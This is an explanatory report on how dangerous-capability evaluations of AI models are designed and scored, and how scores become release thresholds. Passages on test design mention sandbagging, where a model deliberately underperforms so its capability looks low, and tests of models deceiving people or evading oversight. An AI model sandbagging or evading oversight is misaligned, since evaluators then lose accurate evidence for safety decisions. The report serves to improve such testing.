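# Standardising dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models for use as risk thresholds

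## What the tests measure and how a score becomes a threshold

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. These models are general-purpose systems that pick up many abilities in training, including some their developers neither intended nor foresaw. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI test new models for dangerous abilities and use the results when deciding whether to release them and with what protections. Standardisation would let a second team test the same model, get a similar score and know what it implies.

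*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the usual distinction between what a model is able to do and what it tends to do. Dangerous-capability evaluations test what it is able to do, while alignment evaluations look for tendencies such as resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that nobody gave it. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, persuasion and building new AI systems. The extreme harms it covers are on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. A model can therefore count as highly dangerous even if it behaves well in ordinary use. Good behaviour matters later, when a developer has to argue that release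 is safe anyway.

### Which abilities developers test

Developers now concentrate on a shorter list. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' association, covers three main domains. The first is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, where most of the Forum's examples are biological. The second is the automation of sophisticated cyberattacks. The third is autonomous AI research and development, where the worry is that a model could build or improve other models, including dangerous ones, with little human help. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control of it.

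The tests vary widely in cost. In the cheapest, a developer runs the new model on standard question sets and checks that it scores below an earlier model already judged safe. A more targeted test focuses on a bottleneck, a skill whose absence experts believe holds would-be attackers back, such as practical laboratory technique. The most expensive tests simulate a long stretch of a harmful project, with some participants using the model and others without it.

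Capability tests don't measure whether a model's safeguards work. Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get at a dangerous ability the model is assumed to have, for instance by trying to talk the model out of its refusals. Refusals can lower a capability score, because a model that declines to answer a virology question gets no marks even if it could have answered. Many attackers could remove the refusals with tricks or some extra training, so developers often run capability tests on a version of the model with its refusals reduced. It is harder to separate a model's abilities from its tendencies. The Forum warns of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, so a bad tendency would produce a reassuringly low capability score.

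### The vocabulary of measurement

To see how the measuring terms differ, suppose a team gives a model fifty family budgets as spreadsheets, each with one mistake, and counts how many mistakes the model corrects.

*Repeatability* is how closely results agree when the same team reruns a test under the same conditions. A test that gives counts of 41 on Monday and 40 on Tuesday has good repeatability, unlike one that gives 41 and 29. The international vocabulary of metrology, maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines a *repeatability condition of measurement* as one with the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, within a short period. A language model picks its words partly at random, so some spread is normal. METR, a research non-profit that tests advanced models, reported in 2024 that success on a task can vary widely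 between runs with identical software and prompts, even with the randomness setting at zero.

*Reproducibility* is how closely results agree when the same model is tested by a different team or with a different set-up. If a second team writes its own instructions, uses its own software and counts 33, the gap of eight is a failure of reproducibility. JCGM defines *measurement reproducibility* as precision under changed conditions, which include different places, operators and measuring systems, possibly with different procedures. It adds that a specification should state what changed and what did not. This is good advice for AI tests, because without such a list nobody can tell whether the eight missing corrections come from the instructions, the software or the marking.

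*Validity* is whether a test measures the capability its makers say it measures. If all fifty mistakes counted in a bookkeeping test are misspelt column headings, the count is a poor measure of bookkeeping skill, even if repeated tests give the same count. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers often do too little to check validity. It gives the example of "capture the flag" exercises, standard hacking puzzles that cover only limited aspects of a real cyberattack.

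*Elicitation* is a team's effort to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, extra training or more computing. Telling the model to re-add every column before it answers is a simple example. A *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. Here, it would be a program that lets the model open the file, recalculate a total, keep notes and try again. Both can raise the score without changing the underlying model. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI-testing bodies, therefore includes elicitation experiments in the design of the test protocol.

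Evaluators have to judge how much elicitation is enough. METR considered it enough if another team could not rapidly and predictably improve the result. The Forum ties the effort to what a realistic adversary could manage, so a test that assumes a lone amateur needs much less elicitation than one that assumes a well-funded group. It also advises leaving some margin, because outsiders keep finding better prompts and tools after a model's release, which can make a result out of date even if the model has not changed.

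A *baseline* is the human or earlier-model performance that a team compares the score with. If trained bookkeepers correct 45 budgets in the same time, a score of 41 looks close to professional level. If last year's model also scored 41, the new one is no better on this test. Human baselines depend on the time allowed, the participants' expertise and pay, and whether they may look things up.

Metrologists settled the definitions for much of this long ago, but AI testers are still working out the practice. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in early 2026 that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

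### Thresholds at the Bletchley and Seoul summits

Governments took up thresholds before there was an agreed way to measure against them. In October 2023, just before the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) set out practices that developers might adopt. One was to specify in advance which assessment results, linked to dangerous capabilities, would trigger protective action. The government wanted these triggers to be based on specific, testable observations, so that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. It acknowledged that predefined tests were unlikely to catch every identified risk reliably, and suggested lower "buffer" thresholds so that developers would act before a model reached the dangerous level.

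At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish safety frameworks, to define when severe risks would be intolerable, and "not [to] develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below the thresholds (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). A day later, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), they singled out two capabilities: giving meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight.

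The companies' pledge allowed each signatory to define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies, most of which define thresholds by capabilities. These policies describe dangerous levels of ability, and the companies check test results against them.

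### The chain from harm to decision

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on acceptable harm, stated as a combination of likelihood and severity. Other industries already use such limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, the paper offers a template with the numbers left blank: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points.

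A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability at which a developer must take specified action, such as adding safety measures. One example is the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making and using a CBRN weapon. This threshold does not specify a probability of attack or a number of deaths.

The two kinds of threshold connect in a series of steps:

1. A regulator or company sets the risk threshold.
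2. It builds a risk model, which maps the pathways from a model's abilities, and from other factors such as theft of the model, to actual harm.
3. It uses the map to find the level of ability at which risk would pass the limit unless safety measures were in place. That level becomes the capability threshold.
4. The company tests its new model. The score serves as an indicator, a sign that the model has or has not reached the capability threshold.
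5. The company uses the comparison in deciding on release. If the model is over the threshold, the company adds safety measures before going ahead.

Koessler and colleagues also describe a more direct method, common in other industries, in which a company estimates the system's risk and compares that estimate with the risk threshold.

The first step, setting a risk limit, includes deciding which events count, over what period and compared with what. The narrower the scope, the stricter the limit should be. US rocket-launch rules, for example, once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, and later replaced them with one combined limit of 100 in a million, about the same total. A twelve-month window would suit a company's planning cycle, but it could leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Where AI adds to an existing danger, the limit would usually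 apply to the added, or marginal, risk. One proposal is to state that increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

For the time being, they recommend that companies rely primarily on capability thresholds, mainly because nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, so estimates depend on modelling and expert judgement. The worst outcomes are rare events, which are hard to estimate in any field. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. A firm with a release at stake has an incentive to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty gives it room to do so. They consider test results significantly less uncertain. They would still use risk thresholds to guide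 where capability thresholds are set, and to inform decisions without determining them. The industry reached a similar position in the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which describes risk thresholds as the most direct link to societal impact but currently challenging to implement.

The argument depends on capability tests being more reliable than risk estimates, and other experts have doubts about that. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how 166 experts rated 98 statements in autumn 2024, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that unreliable risk estimates make risk thresholds hard to set and evaluate averaged 1.23. The matching statement about capability thresholds and the limits of model evaluations averaged 1.21. Private-sector respondents agreed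 much less with the second statement, averaging 0.67 against 1.46 for everyone else. These averages show how widely experts recognised each problem, not how large it is, so they do not refute Koessler and colleagues, but they do suggest that moving from risk to capability replaces one hard measurement with another.

The danger from a given ability depends on how many people want to misuse it, what other resources they have and how well society has prepared, but a capability threshold on its own accounts for none of these. Koessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and neglected how likely that was. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that capability thresholds were still the most common criterion. They made much the same criticism, that a developer struggles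 to justify any particular safety measure when a threshold isn't tied to a concrete accident or attack. They added that if each company compares its new model with its own last one, or with a competitor's, every step can look small while the total risk climbs.

### An early specification: METR's 2024 protocol

In March 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit, METR published an example of a test that might suit such commitments. It covered only autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out substantial harmful tasks from start to finish without humans as the bottleneck. METR wanted a test that a developer could specify in advance, that left little to the judgement of a few insiders, and that an outside evaluator could check. It should need only a small team, around a month and a few million dollars. METR also wanted a continuous, "evenly-spaced" score instead of a single pass mark, so that a developer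 could see how close a model was to the threshold and forecast when a successor might cross it.

METR sorted tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, from a few minutes up to 256 hours. The levels are "evenly spaced" in that each is about four times as long as the one below. To score a model, the evaluator averages its success rate within each level, adds the averages to get a total *L*, and converts it into a time horizon in hours, *H* = 4^*L* / 60. In one of METR's examples, a model completes all the tasks at the lowest level, then 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% at the next four, and none above, which gives a total of about 3.3 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. Because each level has a fixed weight, METR could add new tasks without moving every threshold.

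Basing a decision on the horizon required three more inputs: the probability of catastrophe that society will accept, the likelihood that a model with a given score could cause one, and an allowance for later improvements. METR said it had no overall mapping that it felt able to defend. It offered only a cautious floor of one hour, below which a model was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. It also conceded that human working time is a poor measure of how difficult a task is for a model, and that it had not verified the scale by experiment.

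METR's protocol, numbered version 0.1, is now dated, and its one-hour floor was a judgement about the models and tests of early 2024. One difficulty that METR raised remains. Fixing a test in advance helps hold a developer to its commitments, but developers often can't know how to write a good test until they have the model. METR expected that a worrying score would often lead a developer to pause and build better tests, and it recognised that a company under commercial pressure could then build tests that gave the result it wanted.

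The requirements still serve as a checklist, and they lead to three questions about any evidence about a dangerous capability. Can the same team, and a different one, reproduce the number? Does it measure the ability that the threshold describes? Could a company or a government reasonably release a model, or hold it back, because of the result?

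## The statistics of passing or failing a threshold

A model's score on a fifty-question test would be somewhat different with another fifty questions of the same kind, even if the model and the software around it stayed the same. Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, applied the standard statistical method for this problem to language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The paper treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger unseen pool, and the score as an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool.

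### Error bars on a score

The *standard error* is roughly how far the score from one draw of questions typically lies from the score on the whole pool. If each answer is either right or wrong, a score of *s* on *n* independent questions has a standard error of √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. If a team drew new questions many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the score on the whole pool.

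The model that corrected 41 of 50 family budgets scored 82% with a standard error of 5.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 93%. With 5,000 budgets, a hundred times as many, the standard error would shrink only tenfold, to about half a point.

The evaluator also has to decide what the score should describe. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which introduces the agency's guidance on statistical models, separates *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy include uncertainty from the choice of questions. A capability threshold describes a general ability, so generalized accuracy, with its wider interval, is usually the relevant measure.

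Language models also vary in how they answer the same question, and the next section reports how much. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this part of the error, but not the part that comes from which questions happen to be in the test. In Miller's worked example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, two attempts per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and further attempts can cut it by at most two thirds. The evaluator has to average the attempts on each question before computing the standard error, because answers to the same question are not independent. Miller advises against lowering the model's randomness setting instead. In a true-or-false example, doing so makes the model certain to pass every question it would otherwise get right 60% of the time, and triples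 the variance between questions.

Related questions add more uncertainty to a score. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions about it. When Miller accounted for this by computing *clustered* standard errors, the standard error for one Anthropic model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how drawing problems from fewer templates affects the spread of scores, using a small mathematics model and a benchmark with many variants of each school problem. With 100 problems from 100 different templates, the score's standard deviation over repeated draws was 2.7 points. With 100 problems from ten templates, ten variants of each, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary formula's 95% intervals stayed about 13.5 points wide, but the share that contained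 the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

A test with few sources contains little information about how much sources differ, so reanalysing its own results only partly corrects the interval. Qiu had more success taking that information from earlier evaluations, which restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for single attempts. When the model had sixteen attempts at each problem and needed only one success, coverage reached only 76% with ten templates. This is a problem for dangerous-capability tests because an attacker can usually keep trying.

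The formula is also unreliable on small tests. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 test results with known true scores and found that 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The problem is worst for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval of zero width, as if the evaluator were certain. For the same result, the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to about 16%. Specialised tests are often this small because good questions are expensive; a set of 510 annotated legal contracts, for example, cost an estimated $2 million.

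Comparing a new model with an older one, as the least demanding safety checks do, is even harder. Miller recommends subtracting the two models' scores question by question, because models tend to find the same questions hard. Detecting a true difference of 3 points four times out of five still takes about 969 questions, in an example where the answers have no random variation. With 198 questions and one randomly varying answer from each model, the test can reliably detect only differences of at least 13.2 points. With ten answers per question from each model, that minimum falls to 7.5 points. A test of this size can therefore show "no significant difference from the previous model" even when the new model is considerably more capable.

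### Verdicts close to the limit

Manufacturers have long made pass-or-fail decisions from small samples. A factory that supplies machined parts may have to show a *process capability index* of at least 1.33. The index is the distance from the parts' average measurement to the nearer tolerance limit, divided by three times the standard deviation of the measurements. The factory estimates it from perhaps 20 to 50 parts, and the buyer compares the estimate with 1.33.

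Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, showed that if a process's true capability index is exactly at the acceptance limit of 1.33, its chance of acceptance tends to 50% as the sample grows, because the estimates scatter evenly around the true value. Measuring more parts does not help in that case, but it does narrow the range around the limit where the verdict is unreliable. Halving that range takes four times as many parts. With 32 parts, the verdict is wrong more than 30% of the time for a process within about 0.05 of the limit. The 50% result follows from standard large-sample statistics and is not new, as *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) points out.

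Jiang and Yang then resampled real measurements of 880 part dimensions. Most verdicts were stable because most dimensions were far from the 1.33 threshold. But for 7.8% of the dimensions, a fresh sample would have reversed the verdict more than one time in five.

Factories can protect themselves with a *guard band*, a margin added to the limit. With a sample of 32 parts, raising the pass mark from 1.33 to 1.621 cuts the chance of accepting a process whose true index is 1.33 to about 5%. But good processes then fail more often, and one whose true index is 1.621 has only an even chance of passing.

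Jiang and Yang write about machined parts and make no proposal for AI, but their coin-toss result requires only that estimates scatter evenly around the true value, so any AI test with a fixed pass mark has the same weakness. Their margin would cover less of the problem in AI because it allows only for sampling error. Poor elicitation systematically lowers scores, and a larger sample does not correct this.

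### How much a clean result proves

In many dangerous-capability evaluations, the model fails every task and so scores far below the pass mark. The question is then how much reassurance failing every task gives. The derivation below, from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), answers this for red-team tests, in which testers send a model prompts designed to draw out harmful answers.

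1. Kaur compares two hypotheses about the model. Under the worrying one, a fraction *p* of prompts draws a harmful answer. Under the acceptable one, the fraction is *rp*. The worked examples set *r* at 0.5, so the acceptable model has half the harm rate.
2. The chance that *n* independent prompts all come back clean is (1 − *p*)^*n* under the worrying hypothesis and (1 − *rp*)^*n* under the acceptable one. Dividing the first by the second gives the *likelihood ratio* of a clean result, Λ = [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)]^*n*. A ratio of 1 is no evidence at all, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence that the model is acceptable.
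3. With 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, and a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the two chances are 59% and 77%. The ratio is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would still think the worrying hypothesis about 44% likely.
4. To push the ratio down to a chosen level τ, the tester needs *n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)] prompts, which is close to −ln τ / (*p*(1 − *r*)) when harm is rare. A harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many prompts.
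5. The level τ comes from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *L* be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of a needless delay, and let *O* be the odds, before the test, that the model is dangerous. Release has the lower expected cost if the odds after the test are no more than 1/*L*. Since the test multiplies the odds by Λ, the rule is to release if Λ is at most τ = 1/(*L* × *O*).

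If a regulator thinks a dangerous release is 100 times as costly as a delay, and starts from even odds, τ is 0.01. The tester then needs about 915 clean trials at a harm rate of 1 in 100, and 9,204 at 1 in 1,000. Kaur's figures for this and two weaker standards are:

| What a clean result has to achieve | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with this harm rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
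| Odds of danger fall tenfold (τ = 0.1) | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds of danger fall a hundredfold (τ = 0.01) | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The test determines neither *L* nor *O*. A company that sets the initial odds of danger at 1 to 10 instead of 1 to 1 needs only τ = 0.1, which halves the number of trials. The company also has an interest in releasing quickly, so Kaur's reporting template includes both *L* and *O* alongside the result.

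A test of any size that produces no harmful answers supports an upper bound on the harm rate. If 520 prompts produce none, the rate is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, with 95% confidence. Kaur also argues against dismissing such tests. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, a run of 520 prompts with no harmful answers provides 1.4 times as much evidence, measured in bits, as a single harmful answer. At 1 in 1,000, the single harmful answer provides more.

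All of this depends on counting trials correctly. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each building on the last reply, has run one trial. It is easy to lose track of what is being counted. For example, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported four problem cases among 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users would encounter.

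### From harmful answers to dangerous abilities

Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, the research group of a security company, acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and dates from 1983. The harm rates are assumed values rather than measurements of particular models. A larger limitation here is that the paper models failures counted over roughly independent prompts, while a capability test often gives a graded score on a hard task, and the developer wants to know whether the model can do the task at all with good elicitation. The figure of 915 trials doesn't apply to that question because it assumes a particular rate at which a dangerous model would produce failures, and a score of 60% on a virology test doesn't provide that rate.

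Kaur is more pessimistic about abilities. If a capable model would only rarely produce the dangerous output, it is almost as likely to get a clean result as an incapable one. The likelihood ratio therefore stays near 1, and adding more prompts of the same kind helps little. But a single success that testers can reproduce is nearly conclusive evidence that the model has the ability.

The solution is a test that a capable model would usually pass. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates, in which a full testing campaign, run from scratch by skilled people, succeeds 90% of the time on a dangerous model and 10% of the time on an acceptable one. A failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 1 in 9, and three independent failures bring the combined ratio below 0.01. If the rates are instead 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than one failure in the first case. The test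 therefore needs a large gap between the two rates, not just a high success rate on dangerous models.

This reasoning and the cost rule also apply to ruling out a capability, provided that the evaluator can estimate both rates. Estimating the rate for capable models requires a *positive control*, in which the testers run the same procedure on a model that they know has the ability and record how often it succeeds. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the rate. If the new model sandbags and the reference model does not, even a good control makes the procedure look more sensitive than it is.

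Long tasks raise a further difficulty, because testers often split them into milestones and start the model at each one separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what testers can infer when the model fails every attempt in such a test. In the paper's example, the model fails ten times at each of four milestones. The aim is to conclude, with 97.5% confidence, that the model has at most a 1 in 100 chance of finishing the whole task within a given number of attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt.

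The same test result can support very different claims, depending on whether an attacker would set up the task so that the model keeps its progress after a failure. If every failure sends the model back to the start, the record covers 169 attempts. If the model keeps the milestones it has passed, the same record covers only 10. Ten failures at a milestone are still compatible with a success rate of several per cent, and a model that keeps its progress needs only one success at each stage, whereas a model that loses its progress needs four in a row.

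Even these figures assume that the model's chance of success at each milestone in real use, whatever has happened up to then, is no higher than its chance from the testers' prepared starting point. The test cannot check this assumption, which could be false if an attacker learns from each failure or has a better scaffold.

### Lower bounds and late detection

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed AI model, but developers also use tests to detect when a series of improving models crosses a threshold. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a simple mathematical model of that process. It places danger on a single scale and arranges the tests along it. The tests at each level have a *sensitivity*, which describes how readily they detect an AI model that has reached that level. The evaluators' estimate of the AI model's danger is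 the highest level at which any test succeeds.

Bova and colleagues assume no false alarms, so their estimate is a lower bound on what the AI system can do. If the tests have a constant sensitivity *k*, the chance that they detect nothing in the last stretch of length *d* below the system's true level is *e*^(−*kd*). When a system has only just crossed the threshold, the distance *d* between the threshold and its true level is tiny, so the tests will probably miss the crossing. Detection becomes likely only as later systems move further past the threshold, so the warning tends to come late.

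Their illustrations use a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5, and danger rises by one level per time step. Highly sensitive tests detect the crossing 0.5 steps late on average. Tests with a quarter of that sensitivity detect it 1.5 steps late on average, and miss it just under 10% of the time. In another scenario, the evaluators have hardly any tests above level 6, perhaps because they ran out of money to build harder ones. The chance of missing the crossing is then about 10% with the sensitive tests and 40% with the weaker ones. If the threshold lies beyond the well-tested range, the chance is over 80% with either kind of test.

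If all the tests were above the threshold, evaluators would have little idea of how fast systems were approaching it, and might take the lack of warning signs as a reason to spend less on testing. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current estimate of ability and tests for more severe dangers. They also expect competition between developers to reduce spending on new tests, making testing less sensitive as systems become more dangerous.

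The numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues could not work out the sensitivities from real evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, another group that tests advanced models. They concede that their assumptions are "unlikely to hold in practise". The assumption about false alarms matters a lot, because a system that passes a poorly designed test without having the dangerous ability would push the estimate above the truth. When a test does measure what it claims to, a success shows that the system has at least that much ability, but a failure does not establish an upper limit without further evidence about how sensitive the test was.

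### The assumptions a developer would have to defend

Error bars reflect random variation in the questions sampled and the answers a model gives. They do not cover the possibility that evaluators tested for the wrong danger or used weak prompts. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that developers should be required to state their assumptions about such matters openly and defend them. They list three assumptions behind a claim that an existing model is safe, and seven more behind a claim that tests will give enough warning about future models. To get that warning, developers look for *precursors*, milder abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones.

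| Assumption | Barnett and Thiergart's assessment in 2024 |
|---|---|
| **Existing models** | |
| Evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm | Possibly defensible for misuse by people; much harder for AI systems acting on their own |
| A model that fails the test task cannot do the dangerous task | Possibly defensible for misuse; unclear how to defend for autonomous systems |
| Evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities | Possibly defensible for misuse, if evaluators have better access than attackers; unclear for autonomous systems |
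| **Future models** | |
| Evaluators have considered every route to harm open to the next models | Not yet defensible for misuse; not feasible for autonomous systems |
| The test tasks are a good measure of the precursors | Same difficulties as for existing models |
| The dangerous ability cannot appear without the precursors | Not rigorously defensible at present |
| Evaluators have drawn out the precursors fully | Same difficulties as for existing models |
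| There is a large enough gap in training computation between the precursors and the danger | Not robustly defensible |
| Evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable | Possibly feasible, if developers have to report honestly |
| Forecasts based on the tests are accurate | No track record yet |

The split between misuse and autonomy comes from what evaluators have to match. To rule out misuse, they have to do at least as well as attackers would, and they can arrange better access to the model than the public has. For an AI system that acts on its own, there is no human attacker to match, so evaluators would have to get close to the true limit of its abilities. The system might also find a route to harm that doesn't require the skill they tested.

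Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish these assumptions and their justifications, except where publication would itself be dangerous, and to have outside experts review them. Developers would have to stop development, and in some cases deployment, if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger or the reviewers found the justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability. On the 2024 assessment, this rule would have stopped any high-risk project whose safety case relied on early warning from precursors, regardless of its test scores. They would still have developers run the tests, because a model's success is informative even when its failure is not. They object to treating failures as proof of safety when nobody has defended the assumptions behind that inference.

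## How much scores change when a test is repeated

Two runs of the same test on the same model rarely give the same score. Researchers have measured this variation by rerunning whole tests and by changing one condition at a time, such as the scaffold or the computing budget. Most used harmless benchmarks, such as customer-service requests, puzzle games and questions about pictures. Their figures show how large the variation can get and where it comes from, but they are not estimates for any particular weapons or cyber test. The same causes affect dangerous-capability tests, because a virology test also samples the model's words at random, runs the model in some software and needs someone to mark the answers. The variation could well be larger in these tests, since they are often small and a long technical answer is harder to mark than a number.

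### Twenty-three runs of one test

LiveMCPBench tests whether a model can complete tasks by choosing among a large collection of software tools. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran its 95 tasks 23 times with the same model and settings. The model completed between 55 tasks (57.9%) and 73 tasks (76.8%) per run, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. For a single run at the mean score, the standard-error formula gives 4.7 points, which is meant to cover both variation between runs and the choice of questions. The scores varied by at least that much even though the questions stayed the same. With a pass mark of 70%, the model would have passed in some runs and failed in others.

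Some of the spread in scores comes from the model being tested, which approaches a task differently each time. The rest comes from the grader, which is also a language model. For each run of a task, the grading software prompts a model to list key points from the task description, then prompts a model to judge whether the work meets them. Because the list is rewritten for every run, identical work can be marked against different criteria. Even with the same list, the grader can judge a borderline case differently from one run to the next.

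Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge that the 23 runs cannot show how much each source of variation contributes. To separate the sources, a team would have to save one set of attempts and grade it many times with the same key points, then many times with new key points each time.

Grading by fixed rules removes the grader's randomness but not its mistakes. Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts review 496 graded attempts from four benchmarks, and they disagreed with the official verdict on 92 (18.5%). The disagreement rate was 30.5% on LiveMCPBench but still 20% on a benchmark that uses fixed rules. In one case from another benchmark, a customer wanted to cancel two flight bookings and asked for the total cost of the others. The model correctly answered $708, but it failed because the rule required the text "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. The rule would fail that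 answer every time, so the result on this question is perfectly repeatable but invalid.

An overall score can also vary much less between repeats than the verdicts on individual tests. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports three repeats of a benchmark for 25 ranked entries. Scores from different repeats correlated at 0.98 or higher, but only 79% of the individual tests gave the same verdict all three times. Averaging removes most of this noise from a ranking, but it doesn't help a developer whose safety conclusion depends on whether the model can do one or two crucial tasks.

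### Changing the scaffold or the settings

A second team will often use its own scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 30,000 attempts at tasks from 22 benchmarks in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* to find out how much this matters. For nine of the benchmarks, they estimated an *inter-scaffold reliability*, which describes how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks would match under two randomly chosen scaffolds. A value of 1 means the rankings match fully, and a value near 0 means one ranking is almost no guide to the other.

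The measure is a ratio of variances, ρ = (*M* + *T*/*n*) / (*M* + *T*/*n* + *S* + *R*/*n*), where *n* is the number of tasks. *M* is the variance from lasting differences between models, and *T* is the variance from models being better at particular tasks. These differences appear under both scaffolds. *S* is the variance from models working better with particular scaffolds, and *R* is the remaining random variation. *S* and *R* make the model rankings differ between the two scaffolds.

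The estimates ranged from 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, to 0.852 (95% interval 0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of scientific programming. Both are rough because each benchmark had results from only two or three scaffolds.

Adding tasks does little to reduce this, because *T*/*n* and *R*/*n* shrink towards zero as *n* grows but *S* stays the same size. Hardy and colleagues calculated that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

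Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold were far more reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994. A company that tests exactly the product it will sell can therefore compare it with other products fairly well. These comparisons are less useful for judging misuse risk, because an attacker with access to the model can often use a different scaffold.

These figures all concern rankings, but a threshold depends on absolute scores. A scaffold that adds ten points to every model's score leaves the ranking unchanged but can push a model over a fixed threshold. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

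In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (September 2026), Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models on τ-bench, a customer-service test, using the four scaffolds that come with it. Changing only the scaffold moved the same model's success rate by up to 26.7 percentage points, a difference of only four tasks out of 15. They treat this as a rough estimate because the noise from single attempts was about as large.

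Their other experiment shows how a scaffold can completely hide differences between models. The task was to extract trade records from an unreliable data service. In the original version, the scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results, and seven models of very different ability all submitted identical data. Zhang and colleagues then left that work to the models and compared the submissions with the correct records. Four models now scored 1, one scored 0.4 and two scored 0. The original grader would not have helped much, because it gave invented records the same mark as correct ones.

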